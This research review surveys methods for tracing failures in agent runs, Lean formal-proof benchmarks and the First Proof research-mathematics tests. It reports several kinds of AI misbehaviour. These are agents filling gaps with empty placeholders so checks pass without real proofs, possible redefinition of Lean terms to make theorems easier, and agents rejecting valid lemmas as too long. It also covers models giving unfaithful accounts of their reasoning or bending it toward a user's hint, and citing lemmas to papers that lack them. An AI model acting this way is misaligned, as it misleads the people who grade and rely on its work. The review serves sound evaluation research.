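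FALAT tries to avoid this by working out how the agents should have approached the task before it looks at their intermediate steps. It then marks suspicious steps and records how they depend on each other, for example whether a later step introduced a new error or only built on an old one. For up to three candidates, a language model judges whether correcting the step would have led to the right answer. Finally, FALAT compares the chosen step with its neighbors.

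The best FALAT setups identified the exact step that caused the failure in 46.0% of the automatically designed runs and 29.1% of the others. In those other runs, setups came within five steps of the labeled step at most 53.4% of the time. Identifying the responsible agent was easier, with the best setups succeeding in 68.0% of the automatically designed runs and 73.0% of the others.

Results from October 2026 are somewhat better:

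| Method | Automatically designed teams | Teams designed by people | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FALAT, best setup for each group | 46.0% | 29.1% | – |
| Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues' method (SOAP) | 47.6% | 34.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, prompted directly | 52.4% | 35.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted directly | 46.0% | 39.3% | – |
| DeFA with GLM-5.2 | – | – | 52.7% |

The scores for direct prompting come from *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The scores are consistent with a test on 63 runs of the first kind and 28 of the second, so 39.3% means 11 of 28 runs. With so few runs, chance could easily explain the differences between the leading methods on the longer runs.

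*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) got the highest score on the full collection. It records how each step used the results of earlier ones, shortlists suspicious steps, and traces how errors spread between them. The step that caused the failure was on the shortlist in 83.2% of the runs. When they kept the same shortlist but removed the information about how errors spread, accuracy fell from 52.7% to 40.2%. This is good evidence that the links between steps help separate causes from consequences.

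Much of DeFA's advantage is in naming the exact step. When GLM-5.2 read the whole record, it chose the right step only 17.9% of the time, but it came within three steps 68.5% of the time, close to DeFA's 71.7%. A developer who reads the surrounding steps anyway may gain little from DeFA's more elaborate method. Long runs remain difficult for every method, and DeFA named the right step only 17.2% of the time in runs of 33 to 130 steps.

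### Correcting a step and running the task again

In both FALAT and DeFA, a language model judges from the written record whether correcting a step would have made the run succeed. Researchers would get stronger evidence by correcting the step, letting the agents continue from there, and checking whether they succeed.

One successful rerun isn't enough, because agents behave differently each time and might have succeeded on a second attempt without any correction. Researchers therefore also need to continue from the same point with the original step in place. The effect of correcting step $t$ is

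$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ corrected}) - P(\text{success} \mid t \text{ unchanged}).$$

Suppose the agents succeed in 8 of 10 reruns with the correction and 3 of 10 without it. The estimated effect is 50 percentage points, with a standard error of about 19. Testing every step of a 29-step run this way would take 580 partial runs. Testing only three candidate steps would take 60, so a method such as FALAT could help choose which steps to test.

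The correction should also contain only what a correct version of that step would have produced. If researchers replaced Laura's flour search with a note that gave both prices and the total, the agent would succeed regardless of any mistakes it had made in later steps.

Some tasks don't allow reruns at all. Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, point out that agents take actions that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file, and that their surroundings respond unpredictably. As an alternative, they compare a model $\pi$ that has had reinforcement learning with its earlier version $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. An action $a$ in situation $s$ gets the score

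$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant from the training. The score is high if training made the action more likely. Under ideal training, it equals the action's expected benefit compared with the model's average action. Real training isn't ideal, and the score doesn't test what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

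Mathematical tasks are often easier to rerun than office work or customer service. Searching the fixed database in GSM-Agent changes nothing, and a harness can restart a Python program from a saved state. Rerunning a task would mainly require computing time and the work of writing fair corrections.

Researchers can also put a known error into a run, as Who&When Pro does, so that they know which step caused the failure. On 300 of its text-based runs, DeFA identified the right step 80.3% of the time, much more often than on the original Who&When collection. The higher score doesn't show that DeFA would do as well on ordinary failures, because deliberate errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones and the two collections contain different tasks.

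A diagnosis can also be useful without being exactly right. When Deng and colleagues used DeFA's explanations to improve the instructions given to spreadsheet agents, accuracy on 100 new tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with the existing method of analyzing failures.

### Labeling every step of an agent's run

Naming one decisive error leaves the rest of the run ungraded. Fan, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *AgentProcessBench*, published in March, had people label all 8,509 agent steps in 1,000 runs. Five models each attempted the same 200 tasks. The labels have three values:

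- *+1* for a correct step that makes progress.
- *0* for a reasonable step that achieves little, such as opening a valid web address that turns out to be unavailable.
- *−1* for a wrong or harmful step.

Every step that depends on an error also gets −1, until the agent corrects the error or moves on to an unrelated part of the task. In Laura's example, the wrong multiplication would get −1 and the step that corrected it would get +1. Opening the wrong receipt would get −1, and so would the final addition.

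Two people labeled each run independently and agreed on 89.1% of the steps. Since most steps fall into two of the three groups, they would have agreed on about 53% by chance. They had seen suggested labels from three language models, which could have made them agree more. But the final labels matched each model's labels only 67% to 72% of the time, so they were not simply copying the models.

The labels show how often agents recover from errors or succeed despite them. In successful runs on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts, 14.0% of the steps were wrong. In failed runs on BFCL, a test of tool calling, 64.3% of the steps were correct and useful. An error found in a failed run therefore may not have caused the failure.

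A model's share of correct steps can also be misleading. Qwen3-4B completed the fewest tasks of the five models, but a fairly high share of its steps were correct. It tended to stop early on hard tasks, before it could build more steps on a mistake. When Fan and colleagues tested 20 models as graders, the models tended to label too many steps as correct and had trouble telling harmless exploration from errors.

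### Which of these data are mathematical?

The evidence about mathematics comes almost entirely from written solutions, while the evidence about agents comes mostly from other subjects.

| Data | What the labels cover | Mathematical? |
|---|---|---|
| PRM800K | About 800,000 steps | Yes |
| ProcessBench | The first error in about 3,400 solutions | Yes |
| Hard2Verify | 1,860 steps in 200 solutions | Yes |
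| FaithSieve's two main datasets | The first error in 550 proofs | Yes |
| Barkallah and colleagues' research papers | 109 errors in 100 papers | Yes |
| First Proof, first round | Whether 21 proofs are valid | Yes |
| First Proof, second round | 24 errors in 16 proofs | Yes |
| Who&When | The decisive error in 184 runs | No, mainly questions for web-using assistants |
| Who&When Pro | Errors placed in runs deliberately | Partly |
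| AgentProcessBench | 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs | No, fact-finding, tool calls and customer service |

Who&When Pro is partly mathematical because one of the eight systems that produced its text-based runs is MathChat, which solves mathematics problems. DeFA's 80.3% is a combined figure for all eight systems.

The figures for Who&When may not apply to mathematical agents. Some mathematical errors are easier to trace because a program can often check an intermediate number or equation. But a false lemma can look reasonable for many steps, while a failed web search is usually obvious, so other errors may be harder to trace. Testing whether the figures apply would require a set of failed mathematical runs in which researchers had corrected and rerun the suspected steps.

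### What the written steps leave out

Step-level scoring treats a written solution as a record of how the model reached its answer, but that record may be inaccurate. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced the calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. One group of internal features estimated the size of the sum while another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. But when the researchers asked the model how it had found the answer, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

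In another of their tests, a user asked the same model to multiply a difficult cosine by 5 and round down, and said they had got 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8 and that 5 × 0.8 = 4. The trace showed that it had worked backwards from the user's 4 to get 0.8. Someone grading the steps would correctly mark the cosine as unsupported, but might blame poor calculation when the cause was the user's hint.

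These studies closely examine a few prompts on one model that is now old, and the researchers found a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. There is similar evidence from harder problems. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports solutions to problems from the Putnam, a university mathematics competition, in which subtly illogical steps made a guess look proved.

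Zheng and colleagues found a related gap when models judge other agents' runs. They trained simple classifiers, called *probes*, to find the decisive error from a model's internal activity as it read the record of a run. On the shorter Who&When runs, a probe on Qwen 2.5 7B was right 47.6% of the time, while the model's own answers were right at most 14.3%. This suggests that the model's internal activity contained information missing from its answers. However, the probe was trained on labeled examples and the prompted model was not, so the probe may have learned, for instance, where in a run decisive errors usually occur. The runs were also not mathematical.

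Failures are harder to trace when a model's reasoning is hidden. Users of reasoning models often see only a summary or the final solution. The experts who labeled Hard2Verify graded finished proofs that models had written after hidden reasoning. If a model concluded in its hidden reasoning that Laura had bought five bags of flour, the first visible error would be 5 × 3 = 15. A grader would mark that line as wrong but could not tell whether the model had misread the question, lost track of the number, or found an error in its earlier reasoning and corrected it wrongly.

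Hidden reasoning affects any claim about why a model failed, but not whether a grader should accept its proof, because a proof's validity depends only on what is written. In an agent's run, the tool calls are more informative than the written explanations between them, because each call determined what the agent saw next. Researchers can test a written explanation in the same way as any other step, by changing it and letting the model continue. If replacing 5 × 3 = 15 with 4 × 3 = 12 leaves the final answer at 20, the model was not relying on that line.

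## What do formal proof tasks add?

Human experts and LLM judges both make mistakes when they grade written proofs. In Lean, a small program called the *kernel* checks every step of a proof mechanically, so formal proof tasks have a grader that is almost never wrong about whether a proof is valid. A model can also use this grader while it works, which changes what its score means.

### What Lean checks

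A Lean theorem consists of a statement and a proof. Take the claim that the squares of all odd numbers leave the same remainder when divided by 8. A correct translation is

```lean
theorem same_remainder :
    ∃ r : ℕ, ∀ n : ℕ, n % 2 = 1 → n ^ 2 % 8 = r := by
  sorry
```

The second line means that there is a number $r$ such that, for every odd $n$, dividing $n^2$ by 8 leaves remainder $r$. The word "sorry" marks a missing proof. To fill it in, one chooses $r = 1$ and writes $n = 2m + 1$, so $n^2 = 4m(m+1) + 1$. Since $m(m+1)$ is always even, the remainder is 1.

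A translator who puts "there is an $r$" in the wrong place gets a different theorem:

```lean
theorem same_remainder :
    ∀ n : ℕ, n % 2 = 1 → ∃ r : ℕ, n ^ 2 % 8 = r := by
  intro n h
  exact ⟨n ^ 2 % 8, rfl⟩
```

This version means only that the square of each odd number leaves some remainder when divided by 8, which could differ from one number to the next. It is trivially true, and the last line proves it by setting $r$ to the remainder itself. The same proof would work with $n$ in place of $n^2$, even though 1 and 3 leave different remainders.

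Lean accepts the second theorem because its proof is valid. Lean guarantees that a proof establishes the formal statement, given the definitions and axioms in use. It does not check *faithfulness*, which is whether the formal statement means the same as the original statement.

Mistakes in research mathematics can be harder to see. *LeanMarathon* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a theorem that puts an upper bound on an infinite sum. Lean gives an infinite sum the value 0 if it doesn't converge, so the formal bound held even for sums that grow without limit. An agent noticed this, and the harness added the missing assumption that the sum converges.

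A model can also change a statement's meaning without editing it. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (Lwin, 2026) gives the example of the Lean term for the greatest element of a set. If a model redefines this term to mean any element of the set, the theorem looks the same but becomes much easier to prove. Careful graders therefore compare the submitted statement and definitions with a protected copy.

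### How often translations are wrong

miniF2F is a collection of 488 competition problems, each written in both English and Lean. Ospanov, Farnia and Yousefzadeh (2025), in *miniF2F-Lean Revisited*, found that the two versions differed for more than half of the problems. Many of the Lean versions were simplified, and 16 were impossible to prove.

The researchers also tested complete systems, in which one model translates a problem into Lean and another proves it. The best pair produced an accepted proof for 77.5% of the test problems. When they gave no credit for proving a greatly simplified problem, the score fell to 49.2%. On a corrected version of the collection, the score was 69.7%.

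LLM judges had understated this problem. On the test half of miniF2F, an LLM judge accepted 97.5% of the translations by a model called Herald, while human experts accepted 62.7%.

Unfaithful statements don't always affect scores this much. *Formal Conjectures* (2026) presents a large collection of research statements in Lean, and an audit of 100 of them found 14 unfaithful. Four were impossible to prove, seven were at least as hard as the originals, and three were weaker than intended. Only the three weaker statements could have led to false successes, so they could have raised a score by at most three points.

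### miniF2F and PutnamBench

Most formal benchmarks test isolated theorems. A person has already translated each problem into a formal language, and Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, contains nearly all the concepts involved. Examples are miniF2F and PutnamBench, which has 672 problems from the Putnam competition.

miniF2F and PutnamBench are now saturated. *MechMath* (2026) reports 242 of 244 problems solved on the test half of miniF2F, and *Formal Conjectures* describes scores above 99% as routine. Even Claude Haiku 5.5, a small general-purpose model, scored 86.9% with the proof-search method in *VERITAS* (2026). Lwin reports that at least four systems have solved every problem on PutnamBench.

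| System | Model | Solved | Average cost per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aleph Prover | Not public | 672 of 672 | $74 |
| Humanfia | GPT-5.6 Sol | 672 of 672 | $44.50 |
| FORALL-LEAN-AGENT | Claude Opus 5 | 672 of 672 | $4.72 |
| NEAR AI | DeepSeek V4 | 672 of 672 | $0.17 |

Costs now distinguish these systems better than scores do, although the runs used different budgets and different versions of the problems. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that the system found 28 Lean statements that did not match the English wording, and the benchmark's maintainers accepted all 28 corrections.

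High scores on familiar problems may also overstate how robust the provers are. *Pythagoras-Prover* (2026) reports that the share of miniF2F problems that no tested prover solved rose from 9.0% to 13.9% when the problems were altered, although some of the alterations may have made them harder.

### Proving theorems that need missing theory

*AutoformBench* (Arnal, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of 341 tasks, built from results whose supporting theory is partly missing from Mathlib. The tasks come from 24 advanced sources, mostly university course notes, on subjects from algebraic geometry to probability. Mathematicians of at least PhD level wrote each target statement in Lean, together with the definitions needed to state it. Another expert and the researchers then audited the Lean code.

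The model receives the Lean statement and the textbook passage, including the ordinary proof. It can edit files, search Mathlib and run Lean, but it has no internet access. It may add any definitions and lemmas it needs. Most tasks (230) have one statement to prove. The other 111 have between 2 and 59, and the model must prove all of them. The grader moves the submission to a clean workspace, confirms that the statements have not changed, and checks the proofs with two separate kernels.

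Each model could spend up to 200 dollars per task. If it gave up before using a tenth of this budget, the harness usually prompted it to continue. The last column shows how many tasks each model would have solved without this rule.

| Model | Tasks solved | Share of 341 | Solved before giving up |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 281 | 82.4% | 269 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 211 | 61.9% | 211 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 201 | 58.9% | 184 |
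| Claude Fable 5 | 181 | 53.1% | 181 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 180 | 52.8% | 141 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 179 | 52.5% | 138 |
| Kimi K3 | 165 | 48.4% | 162 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 152 | 44.6% | 146 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 150 | 44.0% | 150 |

The rule matters most in the middle of the table. Without it, Gemini 3.7 Flash would drop from sixth place to last, and Kimi K3 would rise from seventh to fifth. GPT-6 Astra's lead doesn't depend on the rule. It solved 66 tasks that no other model solved, and missed only one that another model solved.

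#### Why the tasks are difficult

Arnal and colleagues conclude that success depends less on the branch of mathematics than on building the missing theory. In GPT-6 Astra's 281 solutions, 94% of the code that the final proofs relied on was in supporting definitions and lemmas. The median solution used 24 such definitions and lemmas. For tasks with only one statement to prove, the share of supporting code was 93%. Fewer models tended to solve the tasks for which Astra's solutions were longer (correlation −0.84).

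These figures alone don't prove the point, because a model can write the same argument as one long proof or as twenty short lemmas, and a long solution may contain harder mathematics. Two other experiments provide better evidence.

In one experiment, the researchers removed the textbook passage. Claude Opus 5 solved 204 tasks with the passage and 200 without it, and Gemini 3.7 Flash solved 136 with it and 133 without it. Both models seem to have used lower effort settings than in the table. Lacking a proof to follow therefore explains few of the failures.

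Opus 5 attempted all the tasks again in the Claude Code harness and solved 20 that it had missed. In 18 of these, both runs took the same mathematical approach, but the original run stopped before finishing the work. For Bézout's theorem, which concerns the number of points where curves meet, the failed run added 442 lines of code and the successful one added 1,740.

A model that can't build any theory of its own could still get full marks on an isolated theorem test, because the library already contains the theory that the proofs need. Opus 5 solved every problem on PutnamBench for less than $5 each on average, but only 62% of the tasks on AutoformBench with a budget of up to $200 each. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all of PutnamBench in one harness and 59% of AutoformBench in another.

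Missing theory may not explain the whole gap, because AutoformBench also uses more advanced concepts and Putnam solutions have been public for years. But nobody could have predicted the size of the gap from two perfect scores on PutnamBench.

People wrote all the target statements in AutoformBench, so it does not measure whether a model can faithfully translate a theorem into formal language.

### Many revisions in one attempt

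Older provers usually wrote many complete proofs for each problem, and Lean checked each one. Goedel-Prover-V2-8B, for example, solved 90.2% of the miniF2F test problems with 8,192 attempts at each. An agent can instead run a draft through Lean, read the error messages, revise it, and submit a proof only when Lean accepts it. *Turing Agent* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) counts this whole process as a single attempt, so its pass@1 score allows one final submission per problem, however many times the agent revised the proof.

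Checking drafts can greatly increase an agent's success rate. If each draft has an independent 10% chance of being correct, an agent that can check 20 drafts succeeds about 88% of the time, so its pass@1 equals the pass@20 of its drafts. Real drafts are not independent, so the success rate may be higher if the agent learns from the error messages, or lower if it keeps repeating the same mistake.

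Lean makes this possible by checking each attempt, so nobody has to find the correct one by hand, provided the formal statement is faithful to the original problem.

The number of revisions behind a score varies widely. In Lwin's run on PutnamBench, the median problem took 7 compilations and the most difficult took 56. Aleph Prover averaged 2,538 Lean checks per problem, with a maximum of 37,061. Both scored 100%, so the scores don't show this difference. Arnal and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models by how many tasks they solve within a fixed budget.

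The researchers also measured how much the feedback matters. On the 230 tasks with one statement to prove, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 163 as an agent but only 6 when it had to answer in one response without tools. These two conditions differ in several ways, so they also removed individual tools on a fixed set of 72 tasks.

| Tools available | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| All tools, three runs | 43, 44, 43 | 38, 36, 38 |
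| No special search of Mathlib | 44 | 35 |
| No scratchpad for testing Lean code | 45 | 36 |
| No tool for compiling the whole project | 39 | 24 |
| Neither way of running Lean | 4 | 1 |

The models could manage without the special search tool because they could still search the library's files. Without any way to run Lean, they failed almost every task. The mathematics was the same in every row, so they must have failed mainly because they couldn't find and correct errors in the code.

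Running the agent again added little once it could revise its work. For each model, 69 of the 72 tasks had the same outcome in all three runs, and the three runs together solved only one more task than the best single run.

#### What Lean's feedback cannot improve

Lean's error messages help an agent write a statement that compiles, but they don't help it notice when the statement has the wrong meaning. Chen and colleagues had their harness, Turing Agent, translate 143 theorems from recent theoretical computer science papers into Lean, and tested whether the statements compiled and whether they had the right meaning.

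| Model in Turing Agent | Statements that compiled | Compiled and judged faithful |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 97.2% | 57.3% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 99.3% | 61.5% |

About two in five of the statements that compiled were therefore unfaithful, as judged by GPT-6.1 Sol. The exact share is less certain than the compilation rates because it depends on an LLM judge.

Turing Agent tries to supply the missing feedback. Once a statement compiles, an agent compares it with the original text, including its assumptions and the order of phrases such as "for every" and "there is", and revises the statement if necessary. With DeepSeek-V4-Pro, this harness produced faithful statements for 61.5% of the theorems, compared with 29.4% for Claude Code using the same model.

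Turing Agent's advantage over Claude Code disappeared when people supplied the Lean statements. On 248 such theorems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro proved 82.7% in Turing Agent and 86.7% in Claude Code. This is consistent with the idea that the extra review mainly helps get the meaning of the statements right.

### Formalizing a whole paper

A research paper may need hundreds of formal lemmas that depend on each other, so one wrong definition can break many proofs. Zhang and colleagues built LeanMarathon to keep such errors from spreading. It stores the whole project as a graph in one Lean file. Each node is a lemma or theorem, with its formal statement, an explanation in ordinary language and a proof or placeholder. A link between two nodes means that the proof of one uses the result of the other.

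The work proceeds in these steps:

1. An agent reads the paper and writes the graph, leaving every proof blank.
2. A reviewer compares the main theorems with the statements that people supplied, and another agent repairs any differences.
3. The harness finds the unproved lemmas whose dependencies already have proofs, and assigns each to a separate agent.
4. Each of these agents first looks for errors in the statement, then tries to prove it. It can't change the formal statement or anyone else's work.
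5. An agent that finds a faulty statement reports it. The repair agent then corrects the affected part of the graph, and the cycle continues.

The LeanMarathon harness, using GPT-5.5 for every agent, formalized seven target theorems from two 2026 papers on problems posed by Paul Erdős. Four came from a paper on when certain infinite sums are irrational, and three from a paper on sets in which no number divides another, and on related questions. The harness proved 258 lemmas and theorems in all, at a cost of about $1,070.

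Much of this work was missing from the papers. One proof of about 62 lines of prose became roughly 84 nodes, and a step that the paper called a routine calculation needed about 14 lemmas. The agents also found and repaired a real gap in one of the published proofs.

Aristotle, a commercial Lean agent, failed on both papers. After more than 40 hours on the first, it left the two hardest results unproved. After more than 24 hours on one theorem from the second, it returned a 24-line file with no proof.

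#### The harness or the model?

The comparison with Aristotle can't separate the effect of the harness from that of the model, because the two systems differ in both. Comparing LeanMarathon with an earlier version provides better evidence. On the first paper, the earlier version ran for about 12 days, left 26 placeholders and proved none of the four targets. The current version proved all four in about three days.

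Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to two changes. They gave the repair agent the original paper; without it, the agent had invented lemmas that the paper never used. They also required the proving agents to identify an actual defect before rejecting a lemma. Previously, these agents could reject a lemma if its proof looked too long, and they often did.

This is good evidence that the model's earlier failure was not due to a lack of mathematical ability. However, the researchers ran each version only once and made both changes at the same time. They had also redesigned the harness after seeing it fail on this paper, though the redesigned harness succeeded on the second paper too.

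The LeanMarathon experiment doesn't show that the harness would work with a weaker model, because every agent used GPT-5.5. On AutoformBench, models using the same harness scored from 150 to 281, while moving Opus 5 to Claude Code raised its score only from 211 to 218. The model may therefore matter more than the harness for proving one theorem, and the harness may matter more for keeping a whole paper consistent. Testing this would require running several models in LeanMarathon and running GPT-5.5 on the same papers in an ordinary coding harness.

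LeanMarathon also failed on a recent disproof of another Erdős conjecture because the proof needed number theory that Mathlib lacks. The agents replaced the missing objects with empty placeholders, so parts of the file passed every automatic check without proving anything about the real problem. The run later stalled because the remaining steps needed the real objects.

*Lea* (Patel, Arturi and colleagues, 2026) leaves the final judgement about meaning to a person. Its system marks a theorem as "verified" when it passes the automatic checks, but only a mathematician can mark it as "audited". If anyone later changes the theorem or a project file it depends on, the system removes the mark.

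## What do tests of whole systems on research mathematics show about the model?

Mathematicians usually test whole systems on research problems. A system may be one model that answers a prompt, or several models that a harness directs for hours. Referees grade only the finished proof, so finding out how much the model contributed requires comparing systems that use the same model.

First Proof tests AI systems on problems that mathematicians have solved in their own research but whose solutions they have not published. After an informal trial in February 2026, the organizers ran the systems themselves on a second batch of problems in June and a third in October.

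### First Proof's third batch

In October, five systems received the same ten problems, from fields such as geometry, topology and statistics. The systems had 24 hours to write proofs, with no human input. Each problem had a human proof of at most 12 pages. Thirty expert reviewers met at Carnegie Mellon University to grade the anonymized proofs. They scored correctness from −1 to 1, and a proof that scored at least 0.5 counted as correct. A missing answer scored zero, so submitting nothing was better than submitting a bad proof.

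The costs in the table come from First Proof (2026) and the lists of models from First Proof's *Third Batch* (2026). *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) gives the scores of all five systems and says which could search the web.

| System | Models | Web search | Correct | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-6 Astra and Astra Pro, two Claude models, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Yes | 9 of 10 | $1,888 |
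| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra | Yes | 7 of 10 | $36 |
| MerLean | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Yes | 4 of 10 | – |
| Siege | Claude Opus 5.5 | No | 3 of 10 | – |
| Humanize | Kimi K3 | No | 0 of 10 | About $2,000 |

Siege submitted proofs for only five problems and was right on three. GPT-6 Astra submitted ten proofs and was right on seven. GPT-6 Astra therefore solved more than twice as many problems, though its proofs were correct only somewhat more often (70% compared with 60%).

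Kimi K3 is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run it. Every proof from the system built on it contained major errors, and the reviewers found it generally less capable than GPT-5.2 Pro, a model from December 2025. First Proof concludes that open-weight systems are much further behind in research mathematics than the roughly four months Epoch AI had measured on general benchmarks.

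That conclusion is better supported for the system than for the model, because First Proof did not run Kimi K3 without its harness, or the same harness with a stronger model. On AutoformBench, where Lean reported every error in a draft, Kimi K3 solved 48% of the tasks. It may be much weaker when it has to find its own errors, but the harness or the lack of web search may also have lowered its First Proof score. First Proof plans to test open-weight systems separately in January 2027 to learn how they fail.

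### The same model with and without a harness

Three of the five systems used GPT-6 Astra, and they solved 4, 7 and 9 problems. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than the model run directly, but it cost $1,852 more, or $926 per additional problem. Running the model directly cost about $5 per solved problem.

Ten problems are too few to show that ProofCouncil is really better than GPT-6 Astra alone. When two systems attempt the same problems, only the problems that one solves and the other misses help to separate them. ProofCouncil missed one problem and GPT-6 Astra missed three, which leaves two possibilities. Either ProofCouncil solved two that GPT-6 Astra missed and GPT-6 Astra solved none that ProofCouncil missed, or the split was three to one. If each of these problems was equally likely to favor either system, ProofCouncil would do at least this well by chance with probability

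$$\left(\tfrac12\right)^2 = \tfrac14 \quad\text{or}\quad \frac{4+1}{2^4} = \tfrac{5}{16}.$$

By the same calculation, ProofCouncil's lead over MerLean (9 to 4) would arise by chance 3% or 6% of the time. This is better evidence that the harness matters, but it compares the best and worst of the three scores, and the two harnesses also call different additional models.

The second batch allows a closer look at the model because three of its four systems used ChatGPT 5.5 Pro as their main model. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) reports the verdict and the cost for each problem. In the table, a pass means the editors judged a proof essentially flawless or in need of only minor revisions.

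| Problem | ChatGPT 5.5 Pro alone | UCLA harness | ProofCouncil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Computability theory | Pass, $13 | Pass, $189 | Pass, $49 |
| 2. Discrete geometry | Pass, $12 | Pass, $562 | Pass, $86 |
| 3. Discrete probability | Fail, $16 | Fail, $637 | Pass, $712 |
| 4. Metric geometry | Fail, $10 | Fail, $208 | Fail, $951 |
| 5. Stochastic equations | Fail, $11 | Fail, $642 | Pass, $313 |
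| 6. Lattice theory | Pass, $11 | Pass, $218 | No output |
| 7. Combinatorial topology | Pass, $13 | Pass, $480 | Pass, $44 |
| 8. Matroids | Fail, $14 | Fail, $757 | Fail, $321 |
| 9. Algebraic combinatorics | Pass, $8 | Pass, $516 | Pass, $36 |
| 10. Von Neumann algebras | Fail, $8 | Fail, $589 | Fail, $673 |
| Total | 5 passes, $117 | 5 passes, $4,799 | 6 passes, $3,186 |

The UCLA harness passed the same five problems as the model alone, at 41 times the cost. ProofCouncil passed two that the model alone failed. It produced nothing for Problem 6 because OpenAI's servers kept returning errors until the harness timed out. First Proof's October figures imply that ProofCouncil passed seven problems in June, which would include Problem 6.

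ProofCouncil also spent a larger share of its total on the five problems that the model alone failed, 93% compared with 59% for the UCLA harness. It spent no more than $86 on any other problem. Part of ProofCouncil's advantage may therefore come from stopping early on easy problems and continuing on hard ones. Part may also come from the Claude and Gemini models it can consult, and the results don't show how much each factor contributed.

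Leaving out Problem 6, ProofCouncil leads four to none or five to one across the two batches. A result at least this favorable would happen by chance about 6% or 11% of the time, respectively. The evidence that ProofCouncil helps is therefore suggestive, and it combines two versions of the model and the harness. If the systems kept differing on about two problems in ten and ProofCouncil won every time, thirty problems would give a split of six to none, which would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.

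A larger test should also give the model alone the same budget as the whole system. For $1,888, First Proof could have run GPT-6 Astra on the whole set about 52 times. If the model had then picked its best proof for each problem and also solved nine, ProofCouncil's design would have added nothing beyond extra computing.

New models improved the results at least as much as harnesses did. In October, GPT-6 Astra alone solved about as many problems as ProofCouncil had in June, at roughly one-ninetieth of the cost. The two batches contained different problems, so this comparison is approximate.

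### Keeping the solutions out of training data

For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues asked for proofs that had never appeared online or in any public forum. They told contributors not to discuss the problems with AI systems unless the service kept no record of the conversation. Contributors also agreed not to work for AI companies from March to September 2026. The organizers then ran every system on their own cloud account.

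The contributors tried their problems on GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, using the service that keeps no records and a limit of 30 minutes. The organizers dropped two candidate problems because the answers followed quickly from published work. None of the three models solved any of the ten problems in the final set.

Because the organizers used only problems that several strong models had failed, scores on the set are weak evidence of how often those models solve research problems in general. Some of the failures may have been bad luck, and the same model could have succeeded on a second attempt. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which the organizers could not include in the screening, solved half of the set a month later.

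A problem's solution can be secret even when the method for solving it has been published. Problem 2 is to prove a result about folding a strip into a Möbius band, the surface made by joining the ends of a strip after a half twist. Its contributor, Richard Schwartz, had published a proof of a closely related result in 2025. Three systems solved the problem by adapting that proof, and some solutions used Schwartz's labels, T, B, D and H, without crediting the paper for the argument. The referees still passed these solutions because the mathematics was correct. A pass on this problem is evidence that a model can recognize and adapt a relevant proof, but not that it could have invented the method.

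### Where the proofs failed

The referees of the second batch repeatedly found that systems worked out routine steps in great detail and passed quickly over the hardest ones. One good example is Problem 3, which concerns weights $w_1, \ldots, w_m$ that add up to 1. Each weight is included in a total with probability $p$, independently of the others. The task is to find the values of $p$ for which, whatever the weights, the total is at least $p$ with probability at least $p$.

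It is fairly easy to show that this fails for many values of $p$. With two equal weights and $p$ between 1/2 and 1, the total reaches $p$ only if both weights count, which has probability $p^2 < p$. With three equal weights and $p$ between 1/3 and 1/2, at least two must count. The probability of that is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3,$$

which is also less than $p$. For $p = 0.4$, for example, it is 0.352.

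The hard part is proving the inequality for smaller values of $p$. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro attempted a proof for every $p$ up to 1/3, but the proof relied on two lemmas, each attributed to a published paper that does not contain it. One of the lemmas would imply a form of an open conjecture. The UCLA harness relied on two similar lemmas, and the referees found a counterexample to one. The harness's attempt cost $637, compared with $16 for the model alone, but did not remove the error.

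ProofCouncil proved the inequality when $p = 1/k$ for any whole number $k$, and when $p = 2/k$ for any whole number $k \geq 6$. The referees passed this partial answer as correct and new. The contributors' own solution is also partial, and covers all $p$ up to $10^{-46}$. A pass in First Proof therefore doesn't always mean that a system has answered the whole question.

No system solved Problem 4, on maps between four-dimensional boxes. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited a theorem that was essentially the statement it had to prove and attributed it to an earlier paper by the problem's contributor, but that paper contains no such theorem. ProofCouncil made some progress and stated clearly that it had not proved the result. The UCLA harness proved a weaker theorem that follows from standard facts. All three answers count as failures, but a mathematician could build on ProofCouncil's and would be misled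 by ChatGPT's.

ChatGPT 5.5 Pro's error in Problem 5 was much harder to notice. The model used a published result as if it held at every point, but the result allows exceptions on a set of probability zero. It identified this step as the key point of its proof. ProofCouncil found a correct argument, different from the human one, that all three referees rated essentially flawless.

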